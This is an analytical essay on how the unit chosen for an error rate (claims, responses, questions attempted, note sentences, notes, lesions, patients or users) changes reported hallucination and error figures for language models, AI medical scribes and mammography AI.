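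With web search, gpt-5-thinking got at most about 1% of claims wrong on these questions, compared with 4.5% on ordinary ChatGPT questions. It made less than a fifth as many errors as o3, a larger reduction than the 65% on ordinary questions. Both tests measure errors per claim, so the difference must come from the questions and the grading.

### GPT-5.2 and a changed test

When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, it led with the error rate per response. *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports that responses with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1. According to its appendix, 93.9% of GPT-5.2's answers and 91.2% of GPT-5.1's were free of errors with web search, so the error rate fell from 8.8% to 6.1%. Without search, it fell from 12.7% to 12.0%, a relative reduction of only about 6%. OpenAI adds that error rates are far lower per claim than per response.

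OpenAI's accompanying *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) defines both units as the GPT-5 card did. The news site Aigazine gives the card's rates as follows.

| | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with an error | 1.1% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Responses with a major error | 7.3% | 8.8% | 5.8% |

The 5.8% is close to the 6.1% in the announcement, and the 8.8% for GPT-5.1 matches exactly. The announcement's answers "without errors" are therefore probably answers without a major error, and some may contain minor ones. By Aigazine's figures, GPT-5.2 improved on GPT-5.1 by 47% per claim and 34% per response, but it improved on the older GPT-5 by only 27% and 21%. OpenAI describes GPT-5.2 in the card as on par with its predecessors or slightly better, a much more modest description than "30% less common".

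OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.2 with web search had a hallucination rate below 1% in each of five fields, including law, tax and news, but doesn't repeat there whether the rate counts claims or responses. It probably counts claims, because the GPT-5 card defined the hallucination rate that way and a rate below 1% is much closer to the 0.8% of claims than to the 5.8% of responses. A lawyer could easily take the figure below 1% to mean that fewer than one answer in 100 contains an error, when the true share might be several times higher.

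Between August and December, GPT-5 Thinking's error rate per claim fell from 4.5% to 1.1%, while its rate per response rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. OpenAI warns that values can vary slightly from those at launch because it tests the latest version of each older model. But an update to the model is unlikely to explain two large changes in opposite directions, so the test probably changed. In August there were about seven false claims for every response with a major error. If that ratio had held in December, responses would have averaged about 47 claims each. OpenAI may have split answers more finely, classed more errors as major, or done both. Comparing the 4.5% for GPT-5 with the 0.8% for GPT-5.2 is therefore unreliable, even though both are shares of claims.

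### A third fewer false claims

In March 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.4's claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, and that its full responses were 18% less likely to contain any errors. Both figures come from questions on which users had reported a factual error. This time the rate per response includes errors of every size, as the rate per claim does, so the gap between 33% and 18% must have another explanation.

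Most responses may have contained several errors, so removing a third of the false claims would make few of them error-free. In every row of the table, the claim error rate falls by a third, assuming ten claims per response and independent errors.

| Claims with an error | Responses with an error | Fall per response |
|---|---|---|
| 30% to 20% | 97% to 89% | 8% |
| 15% to 10% | 80% to 65% | 19% |
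| 3% to 2% | 26% to 18% | 30% |
| 0.3% to 0.2% | 3.0% to 2.0% | 33% |

The second row is close to what OpenAI reported. An error rate of 10% to 15% per claim would be very high for ordinary questions but is plausible for questions that an earlier model had answered incorrectly.

The other possible explanation is that GPT-5.4 gave longer answers. On HealthBench, a test of health conversations, its responses averaged 3,311 characters, 24% more than GPT-5.2's 2,676, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). If GPT-5.4 also made 24% more claims on the reported questions, and errors were rare, a 33% lower error rate per claim would leave about 17% fewer faulty responses, which is as close to 18% as the figure from the first explanation. Absolute rates would help decide between the two, but OpenAI gave none in the announcement, and the system card has no factuality test among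 its baseline safety evaluations.

The gap widened with the next model. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT 5.5*, gives a 23% improvement for individual claims, again on conversations where users had reported errors. The newsletter writer karozieminski puts the improvement per response at only 3% and attributes the difference to the number of facts in each answer. This could account for the gap, because if the error rate per claim fell by 23% while answers contained about a quarter more claims, the share of answers with an error would barely change, though the answers would contain more correct information.

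OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.5's claims are 23% more likely to be correct, but it probably meant that false claims became 23% rarer. For GPT-5.4, it had written that claims were 33% less likely to be false, which is a very different measure. For example, if the share of false claims fell by 23%, from 15% to 11.6%, the share of correct claims would rise from 85% to 88.4%, making a claim only 4% more likely to be correct. A literal 23% increase is possible only if no more than about 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct.

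#### Fewer hallucinated claims per what?

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), which announces a new default model for ChatGPT, gives no denominator for its error figures. The model "produced 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims" than GPT-5.3 Instant on questions about subjects such as medicine, law and finance. It also made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on difficult conversations that users had reported. Each figure could be a reduction in the share of claims that are false or in the number of false claims.

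The difference matters because the new model writes roughly 30% fewer words, according to DataNorth's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 Instant* (2026). Suppose the number of claims also fell by 30%. If OpenAI counted false claims, the error rate per claim fell by 32% on the high-stakes questions and 10% on the reported conversations. If it measured the share of claims that were false, the error rate per claim fell by 52.5% and 37.3%, and the number of false claims in an average high-stakes answer fell by about two-thirds.

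OpenAI describes the new answers as tighter "without losing substance". If so, the number of claims may have hardly changed, and the two readings would give nearly the same result. Publishing the number of correct claims per response, as OpenAI did for GPT-5, would settle the question.

#### Questions that users have reported

To evaluate GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI again used conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two measures, the share of responses with any error and the share that repeat the error the user reported. Both count responses rather than claims. OpenAI found that Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the reported ones.

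OpenAI says that the absolute rates on these conversations should be much higher than in ordinary use. The comparison between models may also be biased because, as thezvi points out, testing a new model on an older model's known failures should give any new model a small advantage. Some errors are partly due to chance, so even the old model would probably avoid some of them on a second attempt. The rate of repeated errors is especially open to this bias, because a new model can avoid the reported error and make a different one. OpenAI's other measure, the share of responses with any error, would still count that response.

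As with summaries, a rate per response favors short answers. In the same card's health tests, long answers earn more points because they have more chances to include something the graders want, so OpenAI lowers the scores of responses longer than 2,000 characters and raises those of shorter ones. The card describes no such adjustment for factual errors.

### Invented software packages

Programmers install ready-made software, called packages, by name from public registries. When language models write code, they sometimes name packages that don't exist. These errors are easier to count than false claims in an essay, because a name is either in the registry or not.

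In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave five models the same 39,969 programming prompts, about half for Python and half for JavaScript. The models produced 199,840 responses in April 2026. For the fourth version of the study, from November 2026, Churilov checked the package names against the live registries. He reported the share of package mentions that were invented and the share of responses with at least one invented name. The last two columns below follow from the published rates.

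| Model | Per package mention | Per response | Refusals | Per response, without refusals | Code with no invented package |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% | 2.4% | 96.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% | 3.4% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% | 3.7% | 88.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% | 2.7% | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% | 3.1% | 66.3% |

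GPT-5.4-mini has the highest error rate per package mention and the lowest per response, but neither ranking is secure. Its rate per mention is significantly higher than Haiku's but not significantly different from DeepSeek's or Gemini's. Its rate per response is not significantly different from Haiku's.

Churilov attributes the change in order mainly to refusals. GPT-5.4-mini declined or returned no usable code for 31.51% of the prompts. A refusal mentions no packages, so it doesn't affect the rate per mention, but it counts as an error-free response in the rate per response. Removing the refusals moves GPT-5.4-mini from first place to third. It doesn't fall to last because it named only about 0.7 packages per response containing code, compared with 0.9 for Gemini and 1.1 for Sonnet.

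A programmer who needs working code would probably care most about the last column. Out of 100 requests, GPT-5.4-mini returned code without an invented package about 66 times and Haiku about 96 times, although their error rates per response are nearly the same. The figures may understate how well GPT-5.4-mini can perform, because Churilov ran it at its lowest reasoning setting to save money. The prompts it refused may also have been harder or easier than the rest, which would affect its rate per mention in a way that nobody can correct afterwards.

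The unit also changes how much worse the models appear at Python than at JavaScript. GPT-5.4-mini invented 5.95% of the packages it mentioned for Python and 2.67% for JavaScript, a ratio of 2.2. The share of responses containing an invented package was 3.85% for Python and 0.59% for JavaScript, a ratio of 6.5. Its JavaScript responses probably named fewer packages, so they had fewer chances to contain an invented one.

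The definition of an error affected the measured rates even though there was a public registry to check against. Earlier versions of the study counted some correct code as wrong because a package can have one name in the registry and another inside a program. They also relied on old lists that lacked recently registered packages. Correcting these and some smaller problems lowered every model's rate per mention by about a fifth. GPT-5.4-mini's rate, for example, fell from 6.10% to 5.02%.

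### Three denominators when a model can abstain

Researchers call it abstention when a model declines to answer a factual question, including by saying "I don't know". Abstaining can be the best thing a model can do, but it makes the denominator of an error rate harder to choose because an abstention is neither a correct answer nor a false one.

SimpleQA is a set of factual questions with short answers. The GPT-5 card gives each model's accuracy and hallucination rate on SimpleQA without web access, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) adds the abstentions for two of the models. Dividing the number of wrong answers by three different totals gives three error rates.

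| | gpt-5-thinking | gpt-5-thinking-mini | gpt-5-thinking-nano | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 55% | 22% | 11% | 24% |
| Wrong | 40% | 26% | 31% | 75% |
| Abstained | 5% | 52% | 58% | 1% |
| Wrong, of all questions | 40% | 26% | 31% | 75% |
| Wrong, of questions attempted | 42% | 54% | 74% | 76% |
| Wrong, of questions not answered correctly | 89% | 33% | 35% | 99% |

OpenAI compares gpt-5-thinking-mini with o4-mini to argue against ranking models by accuracy alone. o4-mini answers slightly more questions correctly, but only because it guesses, and it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so if a test awards points only for right answers, guessing is a better strategy than declining to answer.

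The ranking of the GPT-5 models depends on the denominator. As a share of all questions, gpt-5-thinking-nano has fewer wrong answers than the much larger gpt-5-thinking. But when nano answers a question, it is wrong 74% of the time, compared with 42% for gpt-5-thinking. Nano has the lower overall rate only because it attempts fewer than half of the questions.

The SimpleQA accuracy and hallucination rates in the GPT-5 card must be shares of all questions. Readers could easily mistake the denominator, because OpenAI describes SimpleQA there as measuring accuracy "for attempted answers". If the rates covered only attempted answers, they would add up to 100% for every model, but for gpt-5-thinking-mini they add up to 48%.

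#### AA-Omniscience and the 86% figure

The testing company Artificial Analysis uses the narrowest of the three denominators in AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge. As karozieminski explains, the hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers, rather than abstentions, among the questions a model failed to answer correctly. GPT-5.5's rate was 86%, and its accuracy of 57% was the highest that Artificial Analysis had recorded. It gave wrong answers to 86% of the remaining 43% of questions, which is 37% of all questions and 39% of those it attempted.

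The 86% figure is a reasonable measure of how often the model guesses when it lacks the answer, but a poor measure of how often users get wrong answers, because its denominator shrinks as a model learns more. If a later model answered 90% of the questions correctly, got 9% wrong and abstained on 1%, its hallucination rate would be 90%. That is higher than GPT-5.5's rate, even though the later model would have given only a quarter as many wrong answers.

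Someone estimating how many false answers a help desk will send out needs the share of all questions that were answered wrongly. Someone deciding whether to believe an answer needs the share of attempted questions that were answered wrongly. A developer training a model to abstain when it doesn't have the right answer would look at the questions it didn't answer correctly, and at the share of those where it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. All three rates are easy to calculate from the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, so researchers who publish those numbers don't have to choose a single rate for their readers.

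Tests that split answers into claims differ in how they count refusals. Dentan and colleagues told their annotators to label a refusal as correct, so a model that often refused would have had a lower error rate both per claim and per answer. If a grader extracts no claim from a refusal, as with the package names, only the error rate per answer falls.

#### What a wrong answer costs

OpenAI proposes that tests deduct more for a confident error than for an abstention. The size of the deduction can change which model ranks higher. If a right answer earns one point and an abstention earns none, gpt-5-thinking scores higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini unless the deduction for a wrong answer exceeds about 2.4 points, because it gives 33 more right answers per 100 questions but also 14 more wrong ones.

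With a penalty of 2.4 points for a wrong answer, however, both models have a negative total, and a user would do better not to ask either. gpt-5-thinking's total is positive only if the penalty is below about 1.4 points, and gpt-5-thinking-mini's only if it is below about 0.85. On these questions, gpt-5-thinking is therefore the better choice whenever the penalty is low enough to make either model worth using, even though its error rate is higher when calculated with two of the three denominators.

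## Sentences, notes and patients in medical AI

An AI scribe is a program that listens to a medical visit and drafts the doctor's note. The American Bazaar's *The ambient AI scribe illusion* (2026) gives hallucination rates for these programs of about 1 to 31 percent, depending on the method and definition, while the commentary *Beyond human ears* cites rates of "around 1–3%". Neither source specifies whether these are percentages of sentences, notes or patients.

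The ends of the wider range probably come from two studies, one that counted sentences and one that counted notes. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reported hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences in 450 notes. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a vendor's comparison by Palm and colleagues that reported hallucinations in 31% of notes. The notes in the first study averaged 29 sentences, and at that length, hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences can easily affect 31% of notes, so the two ends of the range may describe about the same performance.

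### From sentences to notes

Asgari and colleagues worked at Tortus AI, a company that develops software for writing medical notes. They ran 18 experiments, each with 25 consultation transcripts. Most of the experiments tested a different set of instructions or steps for GPT-4. Two doctors compared every sentence of each note with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. Because the notes came from written transcripts, the results exclude any false text that a speech recognizer such as Whisper might have added.

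The doctors found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 sentences, an average of 0.42 hallucinated sentences per note. If errors were independent, 35% of notes would contain at least one, and the share can't exceed 42%. Of the 191 hallucinations, 84 were major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. By the same calculation, about 17% of notes, and at most 19%, would contain a major hallucination.

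The paper doesn't give the number of affected notes, but its other figures lower the upper limit. In Experiment 5, GPT-4 first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from the list. This made the notes much worse. The 25 notes contained 54 hallucinations, more than a quarter of the total for all 18 experiments. At most 162 of the 450 notes (36%) could contain a hallucination, which would happen if all 25 were affected and the other 137 hallucinations were each in a different note. If hallucinations were independent within Experiment 5 and within the other 17 experiments, the share would be about 31%.

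The 1.47% is therefore an average over very different versions. Experiment 11 had only 3 hallucinations in 25 notes, and without Experiment 5 the overall rate would be about 1.1%. Although the paper describes all 450 notes as the work of a language model, clinicians wrote the notes in Experiment 17. In Experiment 15, GPT-4 revised notes that already contained many errors, and Experiment 18 used a different collection of consultations. The total must include all three, since 18 experiments of 25 notes each make 450. The clinicians' notes are too few to change the average much, but 1.47% is still not the error rate of a particular product.

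### Omissions per transcript sentence

Asgari and colleagues also report an omission rate of 3.45% of transcript sentences. This figure is a little more than twice the hallucination rate, but the two can't be compared directly because the hallucination rate is a share of note sentences.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Number found | 191 | 1,712 |
| Divided by | 12,999 note sentences | 49,590 transcript sentences |
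| Published rate | 1.47% | 3.45% |
| Per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

A transcript had about 110 sentences, nearly four times as many as a note, so omissions outnumbered hallucinations by nine to one. The transcript is also an odd denominator because much of a consultation is greetings, repetition and small talk that no doctor would write down. If only a third of the sentences were worth recording, the omission rate for those sentences would be about 10%. A talkative patient lowers the published rate without making the note more complete. But one missing fact can take up several transcript sentences, such as a question and its answer, so there may be fewer than 1,712 missing facts.

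The choice of unit also affects how harm is assessed. Asgari and colleagues found that 44% of hallucinations were major, compared with 16.7% of omissions, and concluded that hallucinations are more likely to affect a patient's care. This is true of any one error picked at random, but omissions were so much more common that a note contained, on average, more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. A doctor with a minute to check a note might therefore do better to look for what is missing, although omissions are harder to see.

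Omissions and hallucinations can share a denominator when the note is a form with fixed fields, because the form determines what belongs in the record. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe with a camera on simulated medication histories. Of 2,160 data points, such as a drug's name or strength, 36 were wrong and 10 were missing, for a total of 46 errors, or 2%.

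### Are the notes better than a doctor's?

Asgari and colleagues state in their abstract that better instructions reduced major errors "below previously reported human note-taking rates". The human rates come from *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues, 2022). Five family doctors in that study listened to 57 mock consultations and corrected the notes the consulting doctors had written. They found an average of 1.3 incorrect statements and 3.9 omissions per note, which Asgari and colleagues round to 1 and 4.

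The five doctors marked an error as critical if it could lead to legal liability, but these averages include errors of every severity. Asgari and colleagues compared them with major errors only. In Experiment 8, one of their two best, the 25 notes had 10 major omissions, or 0.4 per note, about a tenth of the human figure of 3.9. Including the 74 minor omissions raises the rate to 3.4 per note, only slightly below the human figure.

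Experiment 11's notes still had fewer errors than the human notes when errors of all severities are counted for both, but by a smaller margin. They had no major omissions, 54 minor ones (2.2 per note), and 0.12 hallucinations per note.

But the two studies differ in more than severity. Moramarco and colleagues covered only the part of the note that records the patient's own account, which averaged 17 sentences. Their reviewers were also strict, marking "bilious" vomiting as an error because the patient hadn't used the word, though doctors sometimes write it by habit. In another human-written note, the study's lead clinician found nothing wrong with what the reviewers had flagged, because the consulting doctor had reasonably inferred it. The reviewers also often disagreed with one another, especially about omissions, since some doctors write down everything and others only the most important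 facts.

Experiment 17 offers a fairer comparison, because clinicians wrote notes from transcripts and the reviewers judged them by the same rules as GPT-4's. The clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations but fewer omissions than those from Experiment 8, one of the best GPT-4 versions. At the rate that Moramarco and colleagues found, 25 human notes would contain about 32 incorrect statements, which is hard to reconcile with a count only slightly above Experiment 8's. Much of GPT-4's apparent advantage over human notes probably comes from the stricter reviewers in the older study.

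In their discussion, Asgari and colleagues argue more carefully that testing each change to the instructions against the same kind of count can bring errors below human levels. The fall from 61 major omissions in Experiment 6 to none in Experiment 11 is good evidence that such testing helps. They acknowledge that they used few transcripts and only one model, and that the right number of omissions depends on who will read the note. They also chose the best versions after seeing the results, which tends to make those versions look better than they are. Even with no major omissions in 25 notes, the 95% upper limit on the share of notes with one is 11%.

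Other human baselines have similar problems. Palm and colleagues found hallucinations in 20% of physicians' notes and 31% of AI notes for the same visits. Fox and colleagues comment that when a standard flags a fifth of physicians' notes, the result reflects the standard as much as the product. The 11-point gap is more informative than either percentage, because the same standard applied to both sets of notes.

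Some comparisons use quality scores instead of counting errors, and these scores can't be converted to an error rate in any unit. HealthDay's *ACP Lower Quality Scores Seen for AI Versus Human Generated Visit Notes* (2026) reports that notes from 11 AI scribes scored lower than human notes on five standardized cases. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 18 AI notes scored 37.1 out of 40 on average, compared with 34.6 for clinicians' notes on the same appointments. The AI notes scored higher overall because they were more thorough and better organized, but they scored slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 compared with 4.83 out of 5).

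### Errors per summary

Before AI scribes became common, researchers often reported the mean number of errors per summary. *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models hallucinate less after learning from examples without hallucinations. Two medical students in the final stage of their training labeled 20 summaries from each version of each model.

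| | Hallucinations per summary | Words per summary | Hallucinations per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original examples | 2.60 | 98 | 27 |
| Llama 2, cleaned examples | 1.55 | 96 | 16 |
| GPT-4, original examples | 0.70 | 151 | 4.6 |
| GPT-4, cleaned examples | 0.40 | 159 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 0.45 | 165 | 2.7 |

With the original examples, Llama 2 produced 3.7 times as many hallucinations per summary as GPT-4. Its summaries were shorter, so it produced nearly six times as many per word. They also left out about 3.8 key facts each, compared with 0.9 for GPT-4.

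Hegselmann and colleagues don't report how many summaries contained hallucinations, but with only 20 summaries per version, the standard deviations they give are enough to work this out. GPT-4 without examples made 9 hallucinations, with a standard deviation of 0.60. Both figures fit only if one summary had two hallucinations and seven had one each, so 8 of the 20 (40%) were affected. With cleaned examples, GPT-4 made 8 hallucinations with a standard deviation of 0.75, so 5 or 6 summaries (25% or 30%) were affected. The two versions are therefore almost equal in mean count but differ more in the share of summaries with at least one hallucination. With so few summaries, neither gap is reliable evidence about which version is better. Any study that publishes a mean should also publish the standard deviation.

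The same students labeled 100 summaries that doctors had written for real patients and found 286 hallucinations, or 2.9 per summary, six times the rate for GPT-4 prompted without examples. Hegselmann and colleagues warn against taking this comparison literally, because the students could check a summary against only one section of the hospital record, while the doctor knew the patient and the rest of the record. A correct statement from another section therefore counted as a hallucination.

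*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* instead counts summaries with at least one error. Of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits, 42% contained hallucinations, 47% omissions and 10% other inaccuracies, while 33% had no errors. If the three kinds of error were independent, 28% would have had none, so errors clustered slightly in the same summaries. Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences from the same family of models, which converts to at most 36% of notes. The 42% is comparable to that note rate, not to the sentence rate, which is nearly thirty times lower. The remaining gap could easily come from the different records, instructions and reviewers.

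### AI scribes in clinics and in simulations

In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) studied an AI scribe used in real visits. In the summer of 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis used the scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts, usually on the same day. They reported omissions in 18% of the rated drafts, hallucinations in 11.5%, and details that the scribe had wrongly included or attributed to the wrong person in 9.3%.

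These percentages overlap because one draft can have several problems. According to the quality scores, 114 drafts (32%) had at least one problem, and the physicians reported 142 problems in them. They rated 23 of these problems (16%) as posing a serious or imminent risk of harm if uncorrected. Those 23 were in 19 drafts, or 5.3% of all drafts reviewed. If the same share held for all 7,545 notes, about 400 drafts would have contained such a problem, or 13 per physician in two months. A physician who hears "94.7% free from significant errors" may not expect to see one every week or so.

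The true rates could be higher. The physicians judged the drafts from memory, without a recording, and would probably miss the omission of a detail they forgot during the visit. They were also volunteers, who may like the technology more than their colleagues do. In the survey, they reported only whether each type of problem was present, not how often it occurred.

The physicians changed a median of 9% of the words in the drafts and left 15% of the drafts untouched. The share of words changed is easy to measure because the software records edits, but it isn't an error rate per word. About 85% of drafts were edited and only 32% had a reported problem, so many of the edits must have been matters of style. These two figures come from different samples of notes, but the gap between them is too wide for the difference in samples to explain.

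*Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025) tested two commercial scribes in a simulation. Medical residents read out scripts based on 11 real visits and then looked for errors in the 44 resulting drafts. They found 127 errors, or 2.9 per draft, but 13 of the drafts had none. If the errors had been scattered at random, about 94% of drafts would have contained at least one, but only 70% did. The affected drafts averaged about four errors. Errors clustered in this way are easier to manage than the same number scattered at random, provided that somebody can tell which drafts contain them.

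The two products made almost the same number of errors (66 and 61), but omissions made up 83% of the first product's errors and 54% of the second's. The first averaged 2.5 omissions per draft and the second 1.5. The second product also had more irrelevant or misplaced text, which raises its total and lowers the share of omissions. Comparing only the shares would exaggerate the difference in how much the products leave out.

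Fox and colleagues ran three commercial AI scribes on 142 consultations, none with real patients, and got 565 notes. Language models proposed thousands of possible errors, and a panel of other model runs then tried to refute each one. The panel confirmed at least one error in 177 notes (31.3%). It confirmed 618 findings in all, but separate searches often found the same error, and grouping the duplicates leaves about 265 distinct errors. The mean number of errors per note is 1.1 with duplicates and 0.5 without them, but the share of notes with at least one error is 31.3% either way.

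| | Notes checked | Errors per note | Notes with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | 44, from scripted visits | 2.9 | 70% |
| Taylor and colleagues | 356, from real visits | 0.4 | 32% |
| Fox and colleagues | 565, from simulated visits | 0.5 | 31% |

The close agreement between the last two rows may be luck. Taylor and colleagues counted each type of problem at most once per draft, and Fox and colleagues could have reported a much higher or lower rate from the same notes. For example, 43% of the notes on the consultations that Moramarco and colleagues also used had a confirmed error. The scribes had no access to patient records, which a hospital's system would often supply. Excluding the invented identities and dates that a record might have prevented lowers the share of all notes with a confirmed error to 24.8%.

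The at-least-one rate becomes useless when the unit is too large. In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, evaluators gave a product a check mark for each type of error they saw at least once. All six products got a check mark for deleted words or omissions, so a buyer can't tell from the check marks which one leaves out the least.

### When an inference counts as a hallucination

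Doctors interpret what patients say as well as recording it. A patient may describe a burning pain after meals and daily ibuprofen, and the note may list "peptic ulcer disease", although nobody used those words. The measured hallucination rate depends heavily on whether such an inference counts as a hallucination or as good medicine.

In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge the claims in notes from 100 visits under two sets of rules. The literal rules counted a claim as hallucinated unless the transcript stated it explicitly. The clinical rules also accepted paraphrases, equivalent drug names and reasonable medical inferences, and let the model consult medical reference works. The average hallucination rate was 35.2% under the literal rules and 9.1% under the clinical ones. Human annotators arrived at 10.4%.

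For one visit, the paper lists 15 claims with both judges' verdicts. The literal judge rejected 12 of them and the clinical judge only 2. Of the ten claims on which they differed, five were paraphrases or drug names. For instance, the literal judge wrongly rejected "lisinopril" because the patient had used the brand name, Zestril. The other five were inferences, such as the ulcer diagnosis and a suggestion to refer the patient to a specialist. Whether these count as hallucinations depends on how the reader defines the term.

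Vachhani and colleagues work for Augnito, a company that sells documentation software, and a lenient definition makes such software look better. The human annotators' 10.4% supports their definition, but similar averages don't prove that the judge and the humans objected to the same claims. The list of 15 claims also leaves out some details in the sample note. The note gives the patient's age as 54, which nobody mentions in the visit, and records 15 "pack-years" of smoking, the equivalent of a pack a day for 15 years, when the patient said only that he had smoked for about 15 years. Under the paper's clinical rules, a specific detail with no basis in the transcript should count as a hallucination.

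In *Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization*, BN, Shing and colleagues (2025) had clinical experts sort the statements in AI summaries into hallucinations, inferences, misunderstandings and statements without a factual error. They counted the first three as errors. The inferred ulcer would therefore raise the error count in their study but not in Augnito's. Publishing the categories separately would let readers use either definition.

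Accepting routine findings as harmless convention is also risky, because a judge might miss some reports of examinations that never took place. Augnito's clinical judge accepted "Alert, in no acute distress", which the doctor never said, as a normal summary of a patient who had walked in and been examined. But Fox and colleagues found that two of the three scribes wrote up physical examinations after telephone consultations.

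Fox and colleagues also measured how much the reviewer's instructions affected the results. They took 1,295 possible errors from about a fifth of their notes and had the same model review them twice. The model confirmed 9.3% of them when it was told to reject an error if there was any defensible reason to do so, and 79.0% when the instructions were more lenient. The share of these notes with at least one confirmed error rose from 28% under the strict instructions to 97% under the lenient ones.

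Human checks suggest that the stricter standard misses real errors. A physician on the research team, who didn't know the panel's verdicts, agreed with 20 of the 21 confirmed errors in the sample but also judged all nine rejected ones to be genuine. The panel had rated those nine as important, so they aren't typical of rejected candidates. Still, 31.3% is probably best read as the share of notes with an error that is hard to dispute.

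### Cancers missed and women screened

Medical AI that reads images raises the same problem of units, because it can either miss a disease or report one that isn't there. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test identifies, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test correctly clears. These measures have different denominators, much as omission and hallucination rates do.

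The best evidence comes from a Swedish randomized trial of about 106,000 women, whose full results Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Radiologists used AI to read the mammograms of half the women, and two radiologists without AI read those of the other half. The researchers counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. The last two rows below are calculated from the published rates.

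| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| False positives, share of women without cancer | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| False positives per cancer found | 2.3 | 3.0 |

Screening missed 19.5% of cancers in the AI group and 26.2% in the other group, a relative reduction of about a quarter. The number of interval cancers per woman was only 12% lower in the AI group, and that difference was not statistically significant. Both comparisons use the same interval cancers, but the first is calculated as a share of all cancers diagnosed, and more cancers were diagnosed in the AI group. Since the women were assigned at random, the two groups should have had about the same number of cancers to begin with.

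The AI group had 1.4 more cancers found at screening per 1,000 women but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. The higher sensitivity is good evidence that AI helps radiologists find cancers, but weaker evidence that fewer women will later learn of a cancer that screening missed. The interval cancer rate per 1,000 women is a better measure of that.

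False positives were equally common per woman with and without AI, so a woman without cancer ran the same risk of a needless recall. With AI, there were fewer false positives per cancer found, which matters to a clinic that has to follow up every suspicious result. Overall accuracy, the share of women with a correct result, would be a poor measure here because so few women have cancer. It was about 98% in both groups, but a program that cleared every woman would be right more than 99% of the time.

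#### Lesions and patients

Many imaging studies use a smaller unit, the lesion, which is a single area of abnormal tissue such as a tumor. Per-lesion sensitivity is the share of lesions a program finds. For per-patient sensitivity, a patient usually counts as found if the program marks at least one lesion, so the larger unit often makes the program look better instead of worse.

It doesn't always. Suppose ten patients have 20 tumors between them. One patient has 11 and the other nine have one each.

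| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Tumors found in the patient with 11 | 11 | 1 |
| Tumors found in the other nine patients | 3 | 9 |
| Per-lesion sensitivity | 70% | 50% |
| Per-patient sensitivity | 40% | 100% |

Program A finds more tumors, but six patients go home with a false all-clear. Program B is better for screening, where any finding leads to further tests. A surgeon who needs to know where all the tumors are would prefer Program A for the patient with 11 tumors, since Program B found only one of them.

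Per-patient sensitivity can also count a wrong mark as a correct detection. If a program misses a tumor but marks a harmless cyst in the same patient, the patient counts as detected unless the study requires the mark to be in the right place. False-positive rates depend on the unit too. Forty false marks on the scans of 200 healthy patients average 0.2 per patient, but they could lead to needless follow-up for 40 people, or for only five if the marks cluster on a few unusual scans.

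## Messages, conversations and users in safety figures

The medical studies ranged in size from a few dozen notes to about 106,000 women. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of weekly users, so a very small share of them can be a million people. A problem that affects 0.15% of cases would more likely than not be absent from a study of 356 notes.

### Over a million people a week

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress. It gives each estimate as a share of the users active in a given week and as a share of messages. The last column assumes 800 million weekly users.

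| Signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

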